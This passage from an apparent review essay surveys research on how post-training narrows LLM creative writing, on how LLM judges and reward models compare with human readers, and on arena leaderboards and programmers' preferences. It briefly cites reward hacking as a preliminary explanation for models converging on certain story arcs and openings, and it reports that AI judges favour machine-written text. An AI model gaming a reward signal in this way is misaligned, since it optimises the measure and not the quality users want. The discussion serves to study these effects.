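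| Word | Share of model stories (%) | Model stories | Novels | Post-training stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 26.5 | 2,428 | 2.7 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 16.7 | 5,200 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 13.1 | 1,221 | 0.0 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 51.2 | 3,005 | 5.5 | 10.1 |

The words are also rare in Olmo 3's pretraining data, and only about 3.8% of its post-training stories contain any of the 11. But that share rises with each stage, from 3.0% of the stories in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that small datasets can have a disproportionate effect when used with a powerful alignment algorithm.

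This suggests that preference data is the cause but doesn't prove it. The SFT data contains 2,092 stories with these words, compared with 548 in the DPO data. Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the preferred answers in the DPO data. DPO trains a model on the difference between the two answers in a pair, so if lighthouses appear equally often in preferred and rejected stories, DPO would do little to make the model write about them. Counting the rejected stories too would be an easy next step. A stronger test would be to retrain Olmo without the lighthouse stories in its preference data.

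The finding also counts against the theory of familiarity bias. If training favored the names that a base model knows best, the heroes should have common names, but Elara is rare outside machine-written fiction. Hamilton and Mimno suggest instead that alignment may teach the model to prefer the safest stories it has seen, because many of Olmo's post-training stories contain copyrighted characters or adult content. A story about a lonely keeper tending a lamp would be safe in this sense. They leave this idea for others to test.

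### Rewarding unusual stories

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, changed the training objective. Their data came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where many people write stories for the same prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. They used DPO on pairs of stories in which the preferred story had more votes, and multiplied the usual loss for each pair by a weight that measures how much the preferred story differs from the other stories for that prompt.

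The weights for each prompt were scaled so that the smallest was 0 and the average was 1. Suppose four stories have average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 from the others. Subtracting the smallest distance from each and rescaling to an average of 1 gives weights of 0, 0.67, 0.67 and 2.67. The model then learns nothing when the most conventional story wins, and four times as much when the most unusual story wins as when either of the middle two does.

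Chung and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B this way, and scored quality with a reward model that predicted Reddit votes. Their best version of Llama came close to human writers in variety and scored only slightly below GPT-4o in quality. Human evaluators also compared two sets of four stories, choosing which set had the best story and which had more variety. They could decline to choose.

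| Comparison | Best story (%) | More varied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted DPO against GPT-4o | 68 to 24 | 100 to 0 |
| Weighted DPO against ordinary DPO | 50 to 34 | 62 to 26 |

Only the second row isolates the effect of the new weights, because both of its models learned from the same human stories. The lead in variety there is statistically significant, but the lead in quality could be due to chance. In the first row, GPT-4o also differs in its base model and all of its training data. Chung and colleagues note that even their models trained without the weights produced more varied writing than the commercial ones, probably because the training data had many different stories for each prompt. The training data therefore probably accounts for much of the difference in the first row.

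The evaluators were five of the paper's authors. They didn't know which model had written which set, but they read summaries instead of full stories, so they judged the ideas and not the prose. The question also favored variety, since a more varied set is more likely to contain one outstanding story. This makes it more relevant to a writer who wants four ideas to choose from than to someone who will read only one.

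Quality dropped when the method had at most four stories per prompt to train on, perhaps because too many preferred stories had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 brought quality back to the level of ordinary DPO but reduced the gain in variety.

### Borrowing from the base model

Other researchers draw on the base model, which still has the missing variety. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, have the finished model rewrite the base model's answers, filter the results for safety and instruction following, and use them to build DPO pairs. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes training the base model further on creative writing, then adding back part of the difference in parameters between the original instruction-tuned and base models.

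In *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) combined text from a base model and a post-trained model token by token. An existing routing program let the base model choose the next word where many words were plausible, while the post-trained model supplied punctuation and the more predictable words. They generated 12,000 answers to writing requests this way, put markers around the passages from the base model, and fine-tuned the post-trained model on the marked text. The resulting model inserts the markers itself and writes more freely between them, so users need to run only one model.

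The table shows scores before and after this training. To measure plot variety, GPT-5-mini reduced each story to a graph of characters, places and events and estimated how much of one graph would have to change to match another. It also scored coherence and relevance out of 5. The last column shows the score out of 10 from a separate reward model trained on human preferences about writing.

| Model | Plot variety | Coherence | Relevance | Writing reward |
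|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.366 → 0.545 | 3.69 → 3.55 | 3.99 → 3.39 | 5.93 → 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.442 → 0.523 | 4.18 → 3.82 | 4.26 → 3.84 | 6.17 → 6.42 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.416 → 0.483 | 4.54 → 3.89 | 4.91 → 4.31 | 5.84 → 6.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.453 → 0.498 | 3.50 → 3.47 | 3.36 → 3.02 | 6.56 → 6.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.466 → 0.478 | 4.45 → 4.36 | 4.76 → 4.01 | 7.39 → 6.32 |

Plots became more varied for all five models, though barely for the last. The writing reward rose for four models, but coherence and relevance fell for all five, so the paper's claim that quality did not suffer is true by only one of the measures. When Sahu and colleagues trained each model on the same texts without markers, plot variety and coherence were always lower than with them, which supports the use of markers.

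Three students also compared Llama's stories from before and after training, seeing five very short stories from each version side by side. They chose the new version as more creative 70.3% of the time and as more varied 57.4% of the time, though the result for variety could be due to chance. They agreed with one another about quality less often than expected by chance, so the researchers dropped those judgments and relied on automatic scores for quality.

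Training a model to write with more variety may also help it learn other things. Sahu and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B the same reinforcement learning on mathematics with and without this training beforehand. Accuracy on AMC, a contest the reinforcement learning didn't target, rose by 5 points with the earlier training and by 0.6 points without it. Both versions gained 3.5 points on MATH, the test the reinforcement learning did target.

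### Variety that stays on the surface

A model can score well on a measure of variety by changing only a story's subject. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, examines two patterns that standard measures miss, a story's emotional arc and the way it opens. Both still converged in a model trained with methods meant to preserve variety. The paper's preliminary explanation is reward hacking, with training amplifying an unstated preference for certain arcs and openings in the preference data.

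This is a serious problem for experiments like Chung and colleagues', who used the same two embedding models to set the training weights and to measure the results. Their model learned to vary its stories in ways those embedding models can detect. It might have written about a king, a bear prince and a diver, and still ended each story with the same quiet hope. The plot graphs in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* capture more than wording or topic because they record who does what and in what order, but they don't record how the mood changes.

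Length can mislead in a similar way, since selecting for varied answers may change their length. *Diverse, not Short* addresses this by choosing preference pairs in which both answers have matched lengths. Training on only 3,000 such pairs made the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 models more varied, with small losses or gains in quality on four creative tasks.

### Models that reason before they write

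Reasoning before answering helps models with code, and Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested whether it also helps with writing. They trained pairs of models under the same conditions, one that wrote a plan before answering and one that answered directly. Most pairs began with SFT on 6,000 requests answered by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then trained every pair with GRPO on about 7,500 real user requests, using a reward model trained on human preferences to score only the final answer. The table gives results on Creative Writing v3, a benchmark scored from 0 to 100, with the direct model first in each cell.

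| Starting model | After SFT (direct / reasoning) | After GRPO (direct / reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 75.2 / 75.1 | 84.2 / 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 78.5 / 78.7 | 83.6 / 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 61.9 / 69.5 | 60.9 / 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 65.4 / 71.0 | 72.6 / 75.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base, no SFT | – | 47.5 / 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base, no SFT | – | 50.7 / 54.0 |

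After GRPO, the reasoning model scored higher in five of six pairs, and its average lead across all six was 1.7 points. In the remaining pair, Llama scored 3.3 points lower with reasoning. Qwen's advantage from reasoning was already there after SFT and shrank during GRPO. For the Qwen base model, GRPO lowered the creative writing scores of both the reasoning and non-reasoning versions, while their scores on chat benchmarks rose sharply.

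Imitating a strong teacher mattered far more. Training on the 6,000 answers from Gemini raised the instruct version of Llama from 55.0 to 78.5 before any reinforcement learning and without any reasoning. Models of similar size that other developers had trained to reason about mathematics did poorly on chat and creative writing, so not every kind of reasoning training helps. Bhaskar and colleagues scored stories one at a time, so the results don't show whether planning made the stories more or less alike.

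### What a higher score from a judge is worth

The best Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.3, ahead of GPT-4o's 77.8. It may not have written better fiction, though, because the evidence on how well these scores track what readers value is discouraging.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, presents 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The researchers removed texts with errors and pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators chose the better text in each pair by creativity, style and emotional effect. Conventional reward models agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time and LLM judges 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the reward models, Skywork's Llama-based model, agreed with the annotators on 49.0% of English fiction pairs. It belongs to the same series as the reward model Bhaskar and colleagues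 used for training.

The average for reward models may be slightly off, because the results list two models with identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. One reward model that reasons before it scores did much better, with 81.8% in English, but two others of that type reached only 57% and 63%.

The gains on Creative Writing v3 still have some value despite these results. Ordinary answers differ in grammar, coherence and whether they follow the request, and reward models can detect faults in these areas. Training against a reward model may therefore make stories more competent without making them more original. *LitBench* (2025) gives more reason for optimism, finding that the strongest general-purpose judges come close to models specially trained to evaluate stories. Its standard is Reddit votes, which also depend on how many people happened to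 see a story. Although Chung and colleagues' reward model had learned from votes on human stories, it rated the human stories below those of the chat models.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested whether post-training makes models favor predictable prose when they judge stories, as it does when they write them. They had models from every training stage of their two families judge pairs of stories from the other family. When asked which story was better, the post-trained judges showed no detectable shift toward the more predictable one, though the data can't rule out a shift of up to about five percentage points on the pairs that differed most.

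They instead found that training made the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to which story came first. When asked which of two texts was more creative, both base models preferred a story to the same words in random order, but every trained judge failed this basic check. One chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. The experiments on creative writing used much stronger judges than these small models, but the wording of the question may affect those judges too.

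Strong AI judges are biased toward machine-written text. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each wrote a section of an academic paper and judged the results against the original by human experts. The judges preferred the models' version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged, although the researchers had expected a good judge to prefer the experts' version. After they adjusted the grading criteria using a set of well-written human sections, the judge ranked human writing higher on new papers too. The test didn't cover fiction, but it would be easy to run on published stories before using a judge's scores to train a writing assistant for novelists.

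## What readers say when they judge the texts

The obvious way to check LLM judges is to ask human readers, but readers' verdicts on AI writing also vary widely. Much of the variation comes from who the readers were, what researchers asked them, and whose writing they compared with the AI's.

### Original or pleasant

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's instruction-tuned version, and one trained with the full Tülu 3 recipe. Both tuned versions started from the base model, so post-training accounts for the differences among the three. Each model wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones.

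Raters recruited online compared pairs of poems on the same topic. Each topic had 15 poems, five by each of three models. Separate tasks covered originality, pleasantness and overall preference, so a rater's answer to one question couldn't influence the next. Four topics and three questions made 12 contests of 60 comparisons each. The table shows how many contests each model's poems won.

| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
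|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's tuned version | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 version | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the three models were equally original, the base model would win all four originality contests only about once in 81 tries. One of its coffee poems is about adenosine and neurotransmitters, while one from the Tülu 3 model calls coffee "a soothing friend." Raters' overall preferences had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. A reward model trained on preferences like these would learn to favor pleasant poems, but not to favor original ones.

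The contest format helped the base model. West and Potts sampled each model until they had 20 poems of the right length, discarding the rest, and a contest rewards the single best poem. The base model's typical poem did badly, with a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, where 8 would be average. Someone who asks for one poem is therefore likely to prefer a tuned model's, but an editor willing to read many might find the most original one among the base model's. Each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons, so the choice of winner is also noisy.

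The tuned models were also more predictable than the base model on a test that doesn't depend on taste. When West and Potts asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models chose 7 far more often.

*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) reports a similar split between what readers like and what they admire. The researchers took ten winning stories from a flash fiction competition and had GPT-4o write a new story from the premise of each. Raters who didn't know the source judged the AI stories kitschier, even when they liked them better. The study had only ten pairs and no base model for comparison, so it can't show whether post-training caused the kitsch.

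### How fine-tuning changed the experts' verdict

Expert readers rated stories by early chat models poorly. For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), ten creative writing experts read 48 stories in groups of four, without knowing that each group had one story from *The New Yorker* and three by AI. On a test of literary devices and language, the magazine's stories passed 88.9% of the time, compared with 36.1% for GPT-4's stories and 13.9% for those of an early Claude model. Those models are long obsolete, and the study compared unedited AI drafts with some of the most heavily edited fiction in English.

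*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) describes a larger experiment that also changed the AI's training. In it, 28 writers from leading American MFA programs in creative writing imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by the author being imitated, a description of the author's style and details of what should happen in the new passage.

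The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and used ordinary SFT to train the model to produce each passage from its description. The training data left out the original passages that the human writers had been asked to match.

The same 28 writers served as expert judges, though never of their own work, alongside 516 college-educated general readers. None knew which passages were by AI. They chose the better-written passage in each pair. In a separate task, they saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to the author's style.

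The paper reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread. An odds ratio of 8.16 here means that the odds of choosing the AI passage were 8.16 times the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the AI's win rate, then

odds ratio = ( p / (1 − p) )²

and 8.16 corresponds to a win rate of 74%. The table converts all the results to win rates.

| Judges and question | Prompted AI wins (%) | Fine-tuned AI wins (%) |
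|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 29 | 74 |
| Experts, quality | 27 | 58 |
| General readers, style | 51 | 80 |
| General readers, quality | 57 | 70 |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' judgment on both questions. General readers already thought the prompted AI wrote better than the MFA writers, and fine-tuning widened the AI's lead.

These results suggest that much of the weakness in the prompted prose came from GPT-4o's default style. After fine-tuning, the model wrote passages that experts preferred, which it had not done when prompted with 20 examples. An automatic detector, Pangram, identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the higher a passage scored as AI-written, the less the experts liked it. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. All three stylistic features the researchers measured, including clichés, accounted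 for about 25%, so most of what the experts disliked remains unidentified.

The experiment didn't include GPT-4o's base model, so it doesn't show that RLHF created the bad habits. The clichés could have come from pretraining text, SFT demonstrations or preference training. Fine-tuning also gave the model a whole career's worth of prose by the author it had to imitate, so its success with the experts could have come from knowing the author or from escaping the default style. Training GPT-4o on the same amount of fiction by other writers would help separate the two explanations. If that also won over the experts, escaping the default style would matter more.

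The result does count against the broad claim that post-training makes models write badly, because the fine-tuning was itself post-training. It is consistent with the coding experiments in which scores rose or fell depending on the choice of SFT data.

The table's first column pools three models and 50 authors, while the second covers only GPT-4o and 30 authors. Each fine-tuned model contributed a single passage, which the researchers paired with three human ones, so the second column is based on 30 AI texts. The experts' 58% for quality is the least certain of the fine-tuned results, because the reported margin of error accounts for variation among readers but not among texts.

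The human writers also had a harder task than the fine-tuned models, because they worked from 20 sample passages instead of complete works and had to write in someone else's voice. Winning at imitating 450 words is weak evidence of who would write the better novel, which needs a coherent plot and consistent characters over hundreds of pages. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that turning such passages into a publishable book would take substantial human work.

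### Experts and general readers

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons the same 28 experts and 131 general readers gave for their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was "easier to follow." Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases when the AI was prompted, and the AI's passage in 62% after it was fine-tuned. These figures are higher than the win rates above, perhaps because they are based on the majority verdict on each pair instead of individual votes.

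In interviews afterward, some of the writers said they were less confident in their judgment after learning that they had chosen AI prose. Their blind choices therefore probably didn't reflect loyalty to AI or to their profession.

The general readers often disagreed with one another. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for the quality of the prompted passages was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. Some general readers may strongly prefer AI prose, others may dislike it, and some may have chosen almost at random, so the 57% win rate doesn't show that most of them mildly prefer it. A reward model that gives each answer a single score would average these tastes.

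A much larger but less controlled test gave a similar result. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a 2026 *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared unlabeled human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI passages. The readers chose to take part, and the quiz used a small selection of passages, which the large number of readers doesn't make up for.

The results also depend on which human writers the models are compared with. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum with 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The 115 raters, who ranged from professors to readers outside academia, did not know the source of the stories. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human stories averaged 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories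 3.27, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI stories scored clearly higher only for authenticity and elaboration. About 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and the stories were also available in Italian translation, so some ratings may reflect the translation.

Experts still found newer models' writing less creative than professional fiction. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had 26 professional writers read passages closely and mark individual expressions. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense and suited its context. The odds that a writer would call an expression creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for fiction from *The New Yorker*. This part of the study used only five passages from each model.

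Saakyan and colleagues also found that unusual wording is a poor measure of creativity. Of the quarter of expressions with the rarest word combinations, about 91% did not count as creative. Some of a base model's extra variety may consist of phrases that are unusual but not creative.

Most of these studies didn't tell readers whether a human or AI wrote the texts, but readers in ordinary life may know. *Know Your Author* (2026) reports an experiment that labeled short stories as written by a human or by AI, or left them unlabeled. Average ratings were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. The differences were too small to distinguish from chance, but ratings varied so much that the experiment could have missed a modest drop caused by the AI label.

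Readers can also fail to recognize AI writing without preferring it. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), researchers coached a model through a series of poetry workshops with criticism and revisions, without changing its parameters. Fifty humanities students and graduates then read three of its poems and three by well-known poets. They labeled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems as human. Careful prompting can evidently hide the usual signs of machine writing in a short poem, but the test didn't measure whether the poems were equally good.

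### How well AI judges agree with people

LLM judges agree with people most when the question is narrow. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, an LLM judge and people checked 100 stories for features such as completeness, genre, tone and whether the story followed the prompt. The judge agreed with the human verdict 89.9% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (91.6%).

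LLM judges agree less with human readers when the question concerns a story's effect on a reader. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes a test of psychological depth in which human raters agreed well with one another, scoring 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. LLM ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, rising to 0.68 for empathy. Alpha and correlation are different statistics, so the gap between them doesn't directly measure how far the LLM judges fell short.

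Tutone and colleagues found much weaker agreement when they had Llama 3.3 70B rate their stories. The table compares its average scores with those of the human raters.

| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | LLM: human stories | LLM: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
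| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

The LLM gave every AI story full marks for creativity, so those scores couldn't help a developer choose among them. It favored the AI stories on all 11 qualities measured. For human stories, the rank correlation between its scores and people's was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

Part of the disagreement arises because each story had only about two human ratings. Averages of so few ratings are unstable, so even a perfect judge would correlate imperfectly with them. But this instability can't explain the LLM's consistent preference for AI stories. Llama 3.3 is an old model, but *Aligning Autoresearch* found a similar bias toward AI text in much newer LLM judges of academic writing.

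The same bias in a reward model could affect training directly. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that existing reward models predicted people's choices much less accurately when people had preferred a human story to an AI one than when both stories were by AI. A model trained with such rewards may learn to write more like other models and less like the human writers readers preferred.

Disagreement among readers only partly explains why conventional reward models and LLM judges perform poorly. *Beyond Correctness* kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, yet these models still did little better than guessing. The best LLM judge reached 68.7% accuracy on the English pairs. Some of the reported differences between genres are less reliable, because the scores for Chinese poetry are consistent with a test of only 11 pairs.

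Better training data can bring a reward model's judgments closer to those of experts. The model in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) learned from professional writers' edits of AI text, treating each edited version as better than the original. It reached 74% accuracy on a test of writing quality, and a check with nine professional writers supported its judgments. The researchers still considered the writing it helped produce far below expert quality.

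Saakyan and colleagues found that GPT-5 was about four times as good as random selection at finding the expressions that experts considered original. On a separate set of passages, experts were also more likely to prefer those with more such expressions. GPT-5 was much worse at finding expressions that didn't fit their context, so an editor could use it to point out promising phrases but couldn't rely on it to catch bad ones.

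### Better stories and a narrower collection

A model can win most pairwise comparisons even if it writes almost the same story every time. Suppose a tuned model writes ten nearly identical stories that readers would each score 7 out of 10. A base model writes ten different stories, one that readers would score 9 and the rest between 2 and 6. The tuned model would win 90% of the possible comparisons, but a magazine that published all ten of its stories would be printing nearly the same story ten times. A writer who read all 20 and kept the best would choose one from the base model.

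This is how Olmo 3's finished models could win 97% of comparisons judged by an LLM while the range of their stories shrank. People have to see several stories from each model together to notice the narrower range, as Sahu and colleagues' annotators did.

The same conflict can arise when people write with AI. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for young readers. One group worked alone, another could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning whether the writers had access to AI.

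Readers rated stories 8.1% higher for novelty when the writers had access to five ideas, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included suitability for publication. They also found these stories better written and more enjoyable. The gains went mostly to writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand. Ratings of how well the stories were written rose by as much as 26.6% for the least creative writers, while the most creative writers gained little.

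But the stories written with access to AI were more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured how similar each story was in meaning to the average of the others in its group. Similarity rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 with five, or about 11% and 9% of the full range of scores among people who worked alone. The stories also moved closer to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers anchored on them. Each writer had a reason to accept the help, even though it made the stories less varied as a group.

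Researchers have found similar convergence in other kinds of writing. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a study by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added about two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's essays did. It also cites a brainstorming experiment in which ideas produced with ChatGPT clustered together.

AI assistance doesn't always make stories more alike. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports a modified version of Doshi and Hauser's experiment that used story plots from ten AI personas prompted to differ from one another. Across 97 stories, access to these plots didn't significantly increase similarity. The smaller sample made an increase harder to detect, but the result suggests that some of the similarity in the original experiment came from giving everyone ideas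 from the same prompt.

These experiments also don't show how much of the convergence comes from post-training. Thirty writers who took advice from the same novelist might also produce similar stories. Repeating Doshi and Hauser's experiment with ideas from the base and tuned versions of one model would separate the effect of post-training from the effect of sharing a source. The base model would need worked examples in its prompt, and both models' ideas would need the same screening. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested only a few fixed combinations of AI, task and users, and describes larger experiments to find which design choices preserve variety.

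## What programmers and other users say and do

People who use a model at work judge answers to their own requests, whereas readers in an experiment judge texts they didn't ask for. Further evidence comes from which suggestions users keep, how long a job takes and whether a colleague accepts the result. These measures often conflict with benchmark scores and with one another.

### How votes become ratings

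The best-known public vote takes place on LMArena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor enters a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Because some models face stronger opponents than others, the site ranks them with the Bradley–Terry model instead of by their share of wins. Reward models also use Bradley–Terry, but they give each answer a reward, while LMArena estimates a single strength score for each language model.

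Suppose model A wins 70% of its comparisons with a weak model, and model B wins 55% of its comparisons with a strong model that beats the weak one 80% of the time. Bradley–Terry estimates B's odds against the weak model by multiplying B's odds against the strong model (55 to 45, or 1.22) by the strong model's odds against the weak one (80 to 20, or 4). The result is about 4.9, a win rate of 83%, so B ranks above A despite winning less often.

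LMArena reports these strengths as Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. A rating averages over all voters and all their prompts, so two models can have the same rating even if one is better at Python and the other at poems.

### Length, formatting and private tests

Voters tend to favor long answers with headings, lists and bold type. In 2024, LMArena's operators introduced a correction called style control, which adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

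P(i beats j) = σ( βᵢ − βⱼ + γ·(zᵢ − zⱼ) )

Here βᵢ is the strength of model i, zᵢ describes the length and formatting of its answer, and γ is the weight that voters give to these features. Fitting γ and the strengths together estimates how the models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. Length mattered most. But a longer answer may also explain more, so the correction can remove credit that a model deserved.

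Companies can also improve a rating by choosing which version of a model to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of two million comparisons and found that LMArena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta privately tested as many as 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

Luck alone would make the highest-rated of 27 versions look better than it is. If all of them were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. That would imply a 53% win rate against a model that is really its equal. New votes on the released version would remove this error, but private testing would still let a company learn what kind of answer visitors like and release the version that gives it.

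LMArena replied that it invites every company to submit more models, and that one company's decision to run more tests isn't unfair to another. It also argued that publishing scores for unreleased models makes no sense, because the public can't try them. The reply is a better defense against the charge of favoritism than against the statistical objection, because extra testing still inflates the ratings of the companies that do the most of it, even if every company is allowed to. Singh and colleagues propose capping private versions at, for example, three at a time and publishing every score. Some of them work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the site and so has an interest in the rules.

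"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena, while the developers of 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. In a controlled experiment, raising the share of arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%.

ArenaHard uses requests from the same website, so the experiment shows that developers can train a model for the requests and tastes of that site's visitors, but not that the model became more useful elsewhere. Such training may also make a model worse at some tasks. In Ivison and colleagues' DPO experiment, training on 2024 arena votes improved instruction following but lowered coding scores.

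### Correct code and obedient code

Programmers care about more than whether code works. They may want short lines, a particular documentation style or a loop instead of recursion. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Vibe Checker*, tested whether people's votes on code correlate with its correctness or with how well it follows such instructions.

The researchers collected no new votes. They took LMArena's coding ratings, which rest on more than 800,000 votes, and compared them with their own tests of 31 models. They measured correctness as pass@1 on BigCodeBench, which covers practical programming, and on LiveCodeBench's contest problems. For obedience, they wrote 30 instructions that a program can check, such as a maximum line length or a limit on the number of branches in each function. They then combined the two measures:

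score = α·(instructions followed) + (1 − α)·(pass@1)

On BigCodeBench, the score's ordinary correlation with the ratings was highest at α = 0.4, and its rank correlation was highest at α = 0.7. Obedience alone predicted the ranking better than correctness alone, with a rank correlation more than 0.1 higher. On contest problems, correctness was the better predictor. The difference makes sense because a contest entry only has to work, while everyday code also has to be read and maintained by other people.

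The finding that a mixture predicts votes best is weaker than it sounds. The search included α = 0 and α = 1, so the best mixture could not predict worse than either measure alone on these 31 models. Choosing α on half of the models and testing it on the other half would be a fairer check. The correlation also doesn't prove that voters reward obedience, because a company that trains its models well is likely to improve obedience, clarity and tone together.

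Asking a model to follow extra instructions can make its code less correct. Adding five instructions to the prompt lowered pass@1 by about 6% of its original value on average, though Claude 4 Opus did slightly better on BigCodeBench with them. When the instructions were introduced one at a time over several turns, models followed more of them, but the average loss on BigCodeBench rose to 9.3%. The best model followed all five instructions on only 46.75% of BigCodeBench tasks when it received them in one prompt.

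In Qwen3's later training, the Qwen Team accepted a loss of 2.7 points on contest problems for a gain of 12 points on instruction following. If programmers weigh the two as Zhong and colleagues' correlations suggest, many would welcome that trade for everyday work.

### Choices inside a code editor

LMArena's visitors type requests into a web page, but many programmers use AI inside an editor that suggests code as they type. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free extension the team built for the editor VS Code. It showed two suggestions from different models, one above the other in random order. Programmers could accept either one with a keystroke, or ignore both and keep typing. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

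The resulting ranking barely correlated with those of three benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench (rank correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.10). It correlated more strongly with Chatbot Arena's general ranking (0.48) and its coding ranking (0.62). However, with only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The experiment found no evidence that benchmarks predict programmers' choices, but it was too small to rule that out.

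Most of the editor requests asked a model to fill a gap in existing code, compared with 2.6% of the coding requests on Chatbot Arena. Models trained to fill gaps, such as DeepSeek Coder and Codestral, did well against larger general models. Preferences varied little between programming languages but a great deal between kinds of task, such as web development and algorithm design.

The votes cover fewer than 1% of the suggestions the extension served, because people voted only when they accepted one. They voted less often when suggestions arrived slowly. The median time to vote was seven seconds, which is enough to notice an irrelevant suggestion but rarely enough to find a subtle bug. First impressions can also mislead chatbot users, as OpenAI learned in 2025 from a GPT-4o update that people liked at first.

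### Whether people work faster with the models they prefer

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured preference and speed in the same experiment. The 243 participants, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could. Some had no AI. The others had either a chat window or automatic suggestions from one of several models, all now obsolete. The table combines both kinds of help for each model, except for GPT-4o, which the researchers tested only in chat.

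| Model | Time per task compared with no AI (seconds) | Suggestions accepted (%) | Chat replies copied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | +10 | 9 | 29 |
| Code Llama 34B | −64 | 5 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 | 15 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | −60 | – | – |

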